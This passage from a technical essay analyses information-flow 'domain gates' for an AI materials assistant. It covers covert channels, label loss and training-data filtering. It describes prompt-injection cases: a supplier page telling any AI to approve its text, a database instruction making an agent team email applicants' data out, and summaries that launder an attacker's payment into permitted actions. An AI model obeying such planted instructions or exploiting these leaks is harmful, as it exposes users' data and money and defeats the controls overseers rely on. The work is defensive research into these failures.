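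The passage being judged can still manipulate an isolated judge. Both AirGapAgent and the Data Abstraction Firewall assume that the user's files are trustworthy, and Abdelnabi and colleagues explicitly exclude files that contain planted instructions. Developers can't make that assumption about the results of a literature search or a supplier's website. A supplier could write that its delivery times are essential materials data, or tell any AI that reads the page to approve all of it. Developers could limit the damage by letting the judge return only the numbers of the sentences to keep, which ordinary software can check. A manipulated judge then couldn't add its own text to the assistant's context, but it could still admit every sentence the supplier wrote.

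## What information passes a gate that works as designed?

Suppose the judge labels every passage correctly, so no sentence about a supplier gets through. The materials assistant could still learn something about suppliers, because a program reveals information through its behavior as well as through the text it passes on. Security engineers call each such route a channel. A channel with *n* distinguishable outcomes carries at most log₂ *n* bits each time it operates.

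The observer here is the assistant, which sees only its own context, but most research on these channels assumes an outside observer who wants a secret. Some of the best-known channels are therefore nearly harmless here, while others carry information during ordinary use, without an attacker.

### Branches that never run

Suppose a planner writes a program that checks 40 powders against the catalogue and drops the ones that are out of stock. Every remaining entry is about chemistry, so a tracker that follows only copied and computed data would label the list "in domain" and let the planner read it. But a planner with the original list can work out which powders are in stock. That is up to 40 bits of information about logistics. This is an implicit flow, and a planner could easily create one by accident.

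CaMeL has a strict mode for such cases. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), this mode passes a condition's label to the steps that depend on the condition, including steps that depend on whether an error occurred. The filtered list would then carry the label of the stock data, and the planner couldn't read it.

Strict mode doesn't cover every case. Suppose the program sets a flag to "usable" and changes it to "unusable" only if the powder is out of stock. If the powder is out of stock, the change runs and the tracker labels the flag "outside". If the powder is in stock, the change doesn't run and the flag stays "usable". A tracker that works only while the program runs can't label the skipped change, so the flag also keeps its old label, "in domain". The planner can then read the flag and conclude that the powder is in stock.

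Fenton described this problem in 1974, and Denning restated it in ordinary program code two years later. Garby and colleagues found it in CaMeL, in an example where an agent manages a bank account. CaMeL refuses to send an email if the account balance directly decides whether the email goes out. But the balance can instead decide whether the program changes a variable, which then decides whether the email goes out. In that case, CaMeL raises the variable's label only on the branch that runs. Garby and colleagues also found a simpler bug, in which inserting an untrusted value into a longer string makes the value trusted. The variable reveals at most one bit, whereas the string can carry any amount of text.

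LLMbda closes the branch channel by halting the program, but the halt is visible. A domain gate could instead have a checker read the whole program before it runs. The checker finds the assignment and can label the flag "outside" whichever branch the program takes. The planner would then never read the flag, which is a loss if it needs the flag to decide whether to look for another powder.

Loops have a similar problem. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a response from the company SentinelAI, describes a program that repeats a harmless request a secret number of times, so anyone who can count the requests learns the number. The paper suggests capping the repetitions or combining them into one request, but doesn't test either remedy.

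### One bit per attempt

When a policy check stops a program, the stop reveals a single bit about the data that caused it. Most information-flow systems allow this leak, as does LLMbda's theorem. The leak becomes dangerous when it can be repeated, as CaMeL's untracked retry loop allows. If something outside the program can keep running it with a different test each time, 20 runs can distinguish up to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities, enough to identify any price below $10,000 to the cent.

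A loop that stops at the first success reveals much less. With a limit of ten attempts, it has only eleven possible outcomes, or about 3.5 bits. An honest planner also has no reason to choose tests that narrow down a price, so this channel should matter little without an attacker.

Developers can close the retry channel by moving the loop inside the tracked program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler approach in multi-CaMeL, a version of CaMeL for teams of agents. Multi-CaMeL avoids the channel by never retrying a failed program, but this means the planner can't correct even a small programming mistake. Multi-CaMeL also uses CaMeL's interpreter, so it still has the problem of the branch that never runs.

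### How much fits into small answers

A gate can also release information deliberately. *L3M* (2026), a framework that runs agents under strict permissions, gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports and needs to know whether a public web page reports a certain kind of fault. A quarantined model reads the page, and ordinary software reduces its reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear". The software also returns "unclear" if the model gives any other reply, fails or times out. The answer may still be wrong, but the page has at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence on the agent per call, provided that the call's timing and failures reveal nothing more.

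The limit on how much information a gate can release grows with every call. An eight-way choice carries at most 3 bits, so 500 of them carry at most 1,500 bits. The table compares this with other things a gate might release.

| What the gate releases | Possible values | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no answer | 2 | 1 |
| A choice from eight | 8 | 3 |
| A purity from 0 to 100 percent, to one decimal place | 1,001 | 10 |
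| A grain size in whole nanometers, up to 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| A sentence of 100 letters and spaces | 27¹⁰⁰ | 475 |
| 500 choices from eight | 8⁵⁰⁰ | 1,500 |
| A number with any number of digits | No limit | No limit |

The 500 choices can therefore carry about three sentences. English is predictable, so compression could fit in a much longer message.

Number fields can carry more information than they appear to. A standard 64-bit number can carry as much as 21 eight-way choices. If a schema accepts numbers of any length, a single 452-digit number can carry as much as all 500 choices. The example schema for the materials laboratory has this weakness because its "value" key accepts any number. Setting a range and a precision for each property would fix it, but some measurements would be rounded.

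These capacities are upper limits. An attacker who controls the quarantined model could use ten bits to identify one company among a thousand, although the assistant would learn nothing from the encoded number unless it knew the code. When no attacker is involved, the subject of an answer matters more than its size. A melting point in whole degrees can carry 12 bits without revealing anything about a company, while "in stock: yes" carries only one bit but is outside the domain.

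### A cap on the total

*L3M* includes a way to limit the total. It splits a research project between a private agent, which can read the source code *S* but has no network access, and a researcher, which can search the web but can't open the project. The private agent mails questions *M* to the researcher, which then sends requests *E* to websites. If *E* depends on *S* only through *M*, then for given public information *Z*,

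I(*S*; *E* | *Z*) ≤ H(*M* | *Z*) ≤ 8*k* bits.

Here I is the information that the requests reveal about the source code, H is the uncertainty about what the mail contains, and *k* is the mail's total length in bytes. However many requests the researcher sends, they can't reveal more about the code than the mail contained. The private agent has to pad its mail to a fixed length, because the length could otherwise carry information. The number and timing of the messages can also carry information. *L3M* doesn't yet enforce such a budget.

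The same reasoning could apply to what a domain gate lets into a context, with outside facts in place of the source code and the gate's answers in place of the mail. The controller would add log₂ *n* to a running total for each answer that depends on an outside fact, and would refuse further answers once the total reached a limit. The labels in FIDES can't keep this count.

The list of possible answers must also be fixed in advance. Garby and colleagues describe a wrapper for LLMbda that releases a value only if it appears on a list written into the program. If the program could build the list after reading the data, the list could carry information and the limit would no longer hold. They haven't yet proved a formal bound for the wrapper. The wrapper also wouldn't suit their banking tasks, where the agent has to release account numbers and amounts that nobody can list beforehand.

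*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) shows how a tight cap restricts useful answers. A cloud model helps to answer questions about private documents but receives only the answers, and a ledger counts what each answer might disclose against a budget. A budget of about 5.8 bits keeps an attacker's chance of guessing a six-digit code at 34 percent or less. Lowering that chance to 0.1 percent requires a budget below 0.01 bits, which leaves almost no room for an answer that uses the document. The median answer in one test used about 14 bits. A budget of 23 bits barely affected the quality of the answers, but it exceeds the 20 bits in the code and so provides no guarantee about it. No code leaked in 48 trials at that setting, which is encouraging but much weaker than a guarantee.

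Counting every possible value also overestimates disclosure, since most answers reveal less than they could. *GIF* (2026) proposes measuring how much a later output reveals about a given piece of the input. It argues that requiring zero influence is impractical for language models, because any token may weakly affect any later one. A controller with such a measure could count only the estimated disclosure of each answer and so release more answers, though an estimate gives less assurance than a count of all possible values.

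A cap on outside information fits a relaxed version of the domain-only rule. The strict version allows no outside facts, and even if the cap were one bit, the assistant could use that bit to obtain the fact that the developers most wanted to keep out.

### Errors, names, order and timing

Error messages are an obvious channel because they are often free text. The message "No stock at the Lyon warehouse" reveals a company's location as well as a delivery problem. If the controller replaces the message with "failed", the assistant still receives one bit of information whenever the failure depends on an outside fact.

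*PerMIT* (2026), a memory system for agents, avoids even this by returning the same placeholder whether the agent may not read the requested item, the item doesn't exist or the system doesn't recognize it. But the agent then can't tell a withheld item from a misspelled name, so its mistakes are harder to correct.

Tool names and descriptions pose a different problem. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trusted and public, so FIDES puts them straight into the context. A description of a "supplier catalogue" with an optional "maximum price" shows the assistant that materials have suppliers and prices. This text is the same whichever company sells the powder, so it satisfies the formal rule and carries zero bits about the outside facts.

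Schema keys, like the catalogue's field names earlier, have the same effect. Developers can read all these names once and rewrite them in terms of materials. But if an outside company can update a tool's description, the gate has to treat that description as a tool output.

Even in honest use, the number of results can reveal outside facts. If the catalogue returns nine entries for zirconia and one for hafnia, the assistant can guess that the market for hafnia is smaller. The order can reveal more, because ten results have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, which can carry about 22 bits. A catalogue sorted from cheapest to most expensive gives the assistant the price ranking without any prices, and a literature search sorted by citations shows how papers rank in popularity among scientists. Variable names can also leak information. FIDES puts a sequence number in each one, so if a gate numbered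 items before removing some, the gaps would show how many it had removed.

A gate can deal with most of this by merging entries that describe the same material, sorting the rest by a property such as purity, and then numbering them. The number of remaining entries still depends on which materials the catalogue sells, so a strict gate would also have to return a fixed number of rows. Sorting by citations is useful in a literature search, and without it the assistant may have to read more papers to find the important ones.

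Timing is a serious channel when the observer is outside the system. Dongol gives an example in which a user approves the exact text of a reply, and an attacker's instruction makes the agent try to send a private value as well. The controller allows the extra message only if the private value matches the approved text. The observer sees the same reply either way, but it arrives one step early if the two match, so an observer who can time the messages learns one bit about the private value.

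The materials assistant can't time anything from text alone. It learns about delays only if the controller adds timestamps, reports timeouts, appends results in the order they arrive, or gives it a tool that reads a clock. CaMeL's interpreter has no clock, and a domain gate could also omit one and return results in the order they were requested. *APPA* (2026), another information-flow system for agents, doesn't cover timing in its formal guarantees. This omission matters more for keeping secrets from outsiders than for limiting what the assistant reads. The same is true of the channel that *PolicySniff* studies, in which a customer who shares a graphics processor with someone else's agent measures their own workload to infer which policy the agent is under.

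### Text that loses its label

All these limits depend on the controller still having the label of each piece of text. If the label disappears, an ordinary paragraph can bring in any amount of outside information. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out that CaMeL's markers are lost once a value enters a model's conversation, for example in a summary. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) attributes such losses to models paraphrasing and combining what they read. Treating everything a model derives from untrusted text as untrusted is safer but brings back the label creep described earlier.

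Labels can also disappear when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, by asking it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent queried a database, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. The coordinator kept the database text in a variable, as CaMeL requires, but then inserted it into its instructions to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted request, so an instruction hidden in the database made it email the applicants' data to an outside address. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data separately.

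Across five models, with 949 attacked tasks each, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent of the time with CaMeL on every agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2 percent may understate the problem, because few of the benchmark's attacks seem to take this route. Under a domain-only rule, information from outside the domain could get through without an attack. If the materials assistant asked a purchasing agent whether a powder was available, and the controller added the reply to the context as ordinary text, the reply could include the supplier's name.

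A single agent can lose labels when its conversation grows too long and the surrounding program compacts it, which means that a model summarizes the earlier part and the agent continues from the summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, November 2026) examines how compaction affects Progent, the defense that derives a list of permitted actions from the user's request. In the study, Progent wrote a new list for each request, because agents completed only 7 of 60 second tasks when it kept the list fixed at the start, compared with 41 of 60 when it wrote new ones.

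Progent treats the latest user message as the user's own words. In all 1,108 recorded automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, the agent inserted its summary of the conversation as a user message. In one example, a banking agent reads a transaction that contains an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the payment. The summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, so Progent's next list of permitted actions includes it.

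The attacker's text doesn't have to look like an instruction. In another test, the user had said which account the rent should go to, and a planted notice gave a different one. When the user later asked to pay the rent, the list that Progent derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91 percent of cases with one model and 59 percent with another. A list derived from the user's own words never allowed that payment.

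When the researchers deleted the attacker's text from 16 summaries, the new lists still permitted additional actions in 9 cases, though they never named the attacker's account. A summary without any of the attacker's text can therefore expand an agent's permissions just because it appears in the wrong place. The same kind of summary did not change the permissions in 28 tests where the program inserted it as a tool result.

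Warnings in the summary help but are a poor substitute for labels. Among summaries that kept the attacker's account number, the account appeared on Progent's list in 7 of the 230 cases where the summary flagged something as suspicious and in 349 of the 536 where it didn't. Fei and colleagues fixed the problem by authenticating each user message when it arrives and giving Progent an exact copy after compaction. No attack succeeded in 40 episodes with this fix.

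The agent still reads the summary, however, so the fix doesn't control what enters its context. A domain gate needs to label the summary with the join of the labels on everything that went into it. If the context contained only in-domain text, the summary is in domain too, so compaction causes no new leak. Out-of-domain text can reach the summary if the summarizer also reads the quarantined model's conversation, or if the gate has already let some through. A supplier's name admitted by mistake can survive in the summary after the original passage is gone, and developers then have no label to help them find it.

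Long-term memory is easier to control because the controller can attach a label whenever the agent stores something. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that *compaction* doesn't offer the same opportunity, because every long session requires it and the summarizer must process the whole conversation. The memory system of *Utility Under Attack* (2026) gives each item a trust level based on its source, and whoever stores the item can lower that level but not raise it above their own. *PerMIT* keeps the untrusted label on summaries of untrusted text until the user has seen and confirmed the exact words.

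Without such rules, a memory system can rewrite a web page's suggestion as a user preference, an error that *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes. The materials assistant could make the same kind of mistake without an attacker, for example by storing "the laboratory prefers the Lyon powder" as a fact about the project.

### What a noninterference proof covers

With subject labels, LLMbda's theorem would cover most of the channels inside a program. It applies to copied data, to branches whether or not they run, and to code that a model writes during the run. It compares everything the observer can see at the end of a run, so it also covers the number and order of results if those carry the right labels. CaMeL's control-flow integrity is weaker, because it allows untrusted data to determine which branch of a plan runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering",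 and noninterference forbids it.

The theorem doesn't cover timing, outside tools that the program doesn't model correctly, or text that stays the same in every run. It also permits the small leak from runs that don't finish, which can grow if an untracked loop repeats them. Like the other guarantees, it depends on correct labels.

Deliberate releases limit the guarantee further. Garby and colleagues' second theorem, which covers endorsement, divides each label into two independent parts and protects only the part that the program doesn't relax. A domain gate that releases a purity figure from a mixed passage relaxes the subject label, which the domain-only rule depends on. If the labels record only the subject, the theorem guarantees nothing once the program may release data freely. The full guarantee can cover the simulator, whose output never needs a release, but not papers and catalogue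 entries that the gate has to edit.

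## What can the model infer from permitted information and from what it already knows?

Even if the developers close all those channels, so that the assistant's context depends only on facts in the domain, the assistant may still infer things about suppliers. Flow control determines which text reaches the model but doesn't limit what the model concludes from it.

Information theory puts a limit on what the context can reveal. Take the domain facts *d* and the outside facts *o* from the formal rule, treat both as uncertain, and let I(*o*; C) be the number of bits that the context C carries about the outside facts. If the gate works perfectly,

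I(*o*; C) ≤ I(*o*; *d*).

The right-hand side is the information that the chemistry carries about the market. It is above zero in cases like the powder whose properties identify its only supplier. The gate may have to withhold some of the chemistry to go below this limit. The formula covers only what the context adds, and anything the model learned about suppliers in training is additional.

### Linked facts

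An epistemic exclusion is a hypothetical limit that prevents an AI from modeling some part of reality, or lets it do so only crudely. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, expects simple ways of building one to fail, because most facts are linked to many others. His example is an AI that doesn't know what is in your basement but predicts everything else in the world very well. To predict your electricity bill, for instance, it would have to account for the freezer in the basement. Such an AI would probably end up with something that functions as a model of the basement without technically being one.

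Yudkowsky also imagines a brilliant mathematician that never learns whether 333 is prime. The digits add up to nine, which shows that 333 is divisible by nine, so the mathematician would have to avoid this standard test whenever it saw 333. Someone could also ask it to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1), and the answer would show that 333 is not prime.

He replies that people want such an exclusion for some practical reason, and a partial one may be good enough for that purpose, even if the model predicts everything else imperfectly or retains some information about the excluded part. The materials assistant is an easier case than the basement, because nobody rewards it for predicting prices or deliveries. A hidden model of the market would be much more useful to it if its developers scored it on how often the laboratory could buy the powders it recommended.

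Research on machine unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it no longer produces certain facts, gives an idea of what it costs to cut the links. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a fact *k* as deeply unlearned only if

*k* ∉ Ω(K \ U, R),

where K is the set of facts the model knew, U is the set it has lost, R is a set of rules of inference, and Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts under those rules. This is close to the closure condition for databases, applied to a model's memory.

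Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, give the example of a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley, two Harry Potter characters, are siblings. If the model still knows that both are children of Arthur and Molly Weasley, it can infer the forgotten fact. The researchers removed 100 facts about the books from each of two open models and compared three ways of choosing what else to remove. The table gives the results for Gemma 4 31B with one of the five unlearning methods they tried.

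| What they removed | How far this weakened the supporting chains of facts (0 to 1) | Answers about nearby facts that stayed the same (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target facts | 0.39 | 93 |
| The targets and every supporting fact they found | 1.00 | 20 |
| The targets and just enough supporting facts to break each chain they found | 0.58 | 84 |

The damage was milder on the other model, where 61 to 74 percent of nearby answers stayed the same after the most thorough removal. A gate should do less harm than removal did on either model, because withholding a field from the context leaves the model's other knowledge intact. But the developers face a similar choice between leaving a chain of inference open and withholding facts the assistant needs. They can also miss a chain, and *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that removed knowledge often leaks through lines of reasoning that the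 removal did not cover.

### From visible fields to hidden ones

In the FIDES tests, the planner made this kind of inference when it changed a user's password without reading the transactions' hidden subject lines. Costa and colleagues report that it could see the amounts and dates, which were labeled trusted, and that it treated a high amount as suspicious.

This is acceptable as a defense against prompt injection. The decision depended only on trusted data, so nobody could have steered it through the subject line, and the context correctly kept its trusted label. Under a domain-only rule, this behavior would be more of a problem, because the planner had inferred something about the hidden part of a record, and no label tracked that inference. The inference was also a guess, since a large payment could be the rent, and the subject line might have shown that.

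As an example of a longer inference, suppose the materials laboratory's developers decide that cost and availability are relevant to choosing materials. The gate lets through prices and delivery times but withholds every company name and address. The assistant looks up five powders in March and again in September, during a long project. The figures are invented.

| Powder | Price per kilogram, March | Price per kilogram, September | Delivery, March | Delivery, September |
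|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zirconia | $140 | $141 | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Alumina | $30 | $30 | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Yttria | $60 | $110 | 5 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Ceria | $25 | $44 | 5 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Lanthana | $20 | $37 | 5 weeks | 15 weeks |

Three powders now cost about 80 percent more and take ten weeks longer to arrive, while the other two have hardly changed. A general shipping problem would probably have delayed all five. The assistant knows from chemistry that yttrium, cerium and lanthanum occur in the same ores and that refiners separate them. The likely explanation is trouble at a mine or refinery that all three depend on.

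A rough calculation shows how strong this inference is. Suppose each powder has an independent 5 percent chance of a long delay, and a shared source has a 1 percent chance of a problem that delays all three. The chance of three independent delays is 0.05³ = 0.000125, so a problem at the shared source is about 0.01 / 0.000125 = 80 times as likely to be the explanation.

The assistant has now worked out part of a supply chain, although nothing in its context described one. If it also learned in training that China refines most of the world's rare earths, which include these three metals, it can guess the country. Withholding only the prices wouldn't help much, because the delivery times show the same pattern. The gate would have to withhold both, or replace them with much coarser information, such as whether the powder is within the project's budget.

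How far a model can get by reasoning depends on its ability and on the hints it receives. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They trained three small models to stop recalling well-known algorithms, then gave them programming problems that required the missing algorithm. For 9 of the 20 algorithms, no model ever succeeded without hints. With a step-by-step explanation in plain language, two of the three models recovered every algorithm at least once.

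These models have only 4 to 12 billion parameters, so their failures are weak evidence about stronger systems. Their successes are also hard to interpret, because unlearning may leave traces of the algorithm. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a stricter test that would also remove every paraphrase and intermediate step from which the result follows. The effect of the hints is the more useful finding for a gate, because permitted text can supply steps a model would not have found by itself.

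### Facts the model learned in training

A gate cannot withhold what a model learned in training. A model trained on ordinary web text has learned about mining companies, shipping routes and export rules, and it can use that knowledge even if the catalogue omits those subjects. A domain-only rule therefore requires a model whose developers kept the excluded subjects out of its training data, as in the STEM AI proposal.

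In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether such filtering produces models with little knowledge of the biology related to biological weapons. They measured this with questions on related but fairly harmless knowledge. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture, on 550 billion tokens of text. The text was unfiltered for one model and filtered for the others.

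The filter had up to two stages. First, a simple program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91 percent of the total, went straight into the training data. The program flagged the rest, and the strong version of the filter discarded them all. In the weak version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents meant for the last part of training, which contained more scientific text, and put about half of them back. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

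The filtered models scored near chance when they rated each possible answer separately, and they did as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. They also resisted retraining on 300 million tokens of the excluded material, which O'Brien and colleagues take as a sign that the knowledge was missing, not just suppressed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that interpretation because some of the resistance may come from the numerical form of the weights.

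In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. Even a few stray words can teach a model something. GPT-2, for example, picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English pages. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and lost a little of its knowledge of biology. Token filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

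These results are encouraging for a domain-only rule, especially since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. Labeling the data is harder. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98 percent of the unwanted material, but only 44 percent of what it flagged was unwanted.

These experiments removed only one subject from a broad collection, whereas the laboratory wants to keep one subject and remove most of the others. The closest comparison may be with models trained only on old texts. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on English text from before 1931. It did worse on standard tests than a twin trained on web data with the same amount of computation. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense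 in 1930 closed only about half of the gap. Poor scans of old pages probably explain part of the rest.

Despite a filter for anachronisms, talkie could also give some correct details of World War II and the founding of the United Nations. Such facts can get past the filter in modern introductions and footnotes to old books. A date is much easier to check than relevance to materials science, so a subject filter would probably leak more.

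### Why filtering and gating need each other

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether filtered models could use the missing information when it appeared in their context. They had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a nonexpert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in their context. They could still understand the facts that filtering had removed, so one search result can restore whatever facts it contains.

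A model can even learn a little of a new skill from its context. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new ones. The models solved some of the problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. One model, talkie, turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus.

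One alternative to a gate is to train the model so that it can't use the excluded text. After circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of unwanted material, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted answering even with the abstract in their context. The protection failed when the researchers both retrained the models and gave them the abstracts, but a laboratory that controls its own model has less reason to worry about that attack. A bigger difficulty is that catalogue entries and papers mix subjects, so the disruption might also affect how the model processes the chemistry in the same passage.

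O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage in the filtered models' ability to use new information, because a company could connect such a model to a database of sensitive knowledge only when a trusted user needs it. Whoever controls the connection then controls what information the model has about the subject, but only because the model didn't learn about the subject in training.

Filtering also makes a gate's mistakes and omissions less serious. In the rare-earths example, the guess about China needed both the delivery times from the catalogue and a fact about world trade from training. A model without that fact could still use chemistry to infer a possible shared refinery, but it would be much less able to name a country. Likewise, a company's name that the gate lets through by mistake reveals less to a model that wasn't trained on text about the company.

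A filtered model may help with the gating. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could distinguish medical from nonmedical text almost as well as an unfiltered model, perhaps because unfamiliar text is easy to recognize. They were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another. A narrow model might therefore flag a passage about business as outside its domain without knowing much about business. Developers would have to run it as a separate copy, as with the probes for off-topic questions.

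### Measuring what a gated model has learned

An evaluator could test how well the assistant predicts excluded facts before and after a gated task. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used two suitable measures on a model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. They collected 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and calculated how much each description surprised the model:

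surprise = −log₂ P(text) / (length of the text in bytes),

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the text. Surprise rose for events after 1913, while for an ordinary modern model it stayed fairly flat. The second measure was recall, for which they asked the model directly what an event was and when it happened. A correct answer about a later event is a sign of a leak.

An unfamiliar style can cause high surprise, as can unfamiliar facts, so *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese with a similar cutoff, recommends comparing the model's surprise with a control model's. For the materials assistant, the evaluator could also compare its surprise at a true sentence about a supplier with its surprise at the same sentence with a different company's name, which cancels most of the effect of style.

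Suppose eight companies might sell a certain powder. Before the task, the assistant gives the right one a probability of 1/8, and afterward it gives that company 1/2. The gain is

log₂ (P after / P before) = log₂ (0.5 / 0.125) = 2 bits.

The evaluator would average the gain over many facts, since a gain on a single fact could be luck. To find what caused the gain, they could repeat the task with the same chemistry and different outside facts, keeping the model's random choices fixed.

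| Result | Likely source of the knowledge |
|---|---|
| The assistant predicts the facts well before the task | Training |
| It improves during the task, and its context changes when the outside facts change | A leak through the gate |
| It improves during the task, and its context stays the same | Inference from permitted facts |

More than one of these can apply to the same fact. An invented catalogue is best for finding leaks through the gate, because the assistant can't have read about made-up companies in training. To test inference, the evaluator would need a real catalogue, because made-up prices and suppliers may not follow the patterns of the real market.

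The questions themselves contain excluded information, since asking which of eight companies sells a powder tells the assistant their names. The evaluator should therefore ask the questions in a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy. Multiple-choice questions can also sometimes be answered without the knowledge they test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the standard version of their biology test, where guessing among four options would score 25. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Even with good questions, a low score is only limited evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, because different questions might bring it out.
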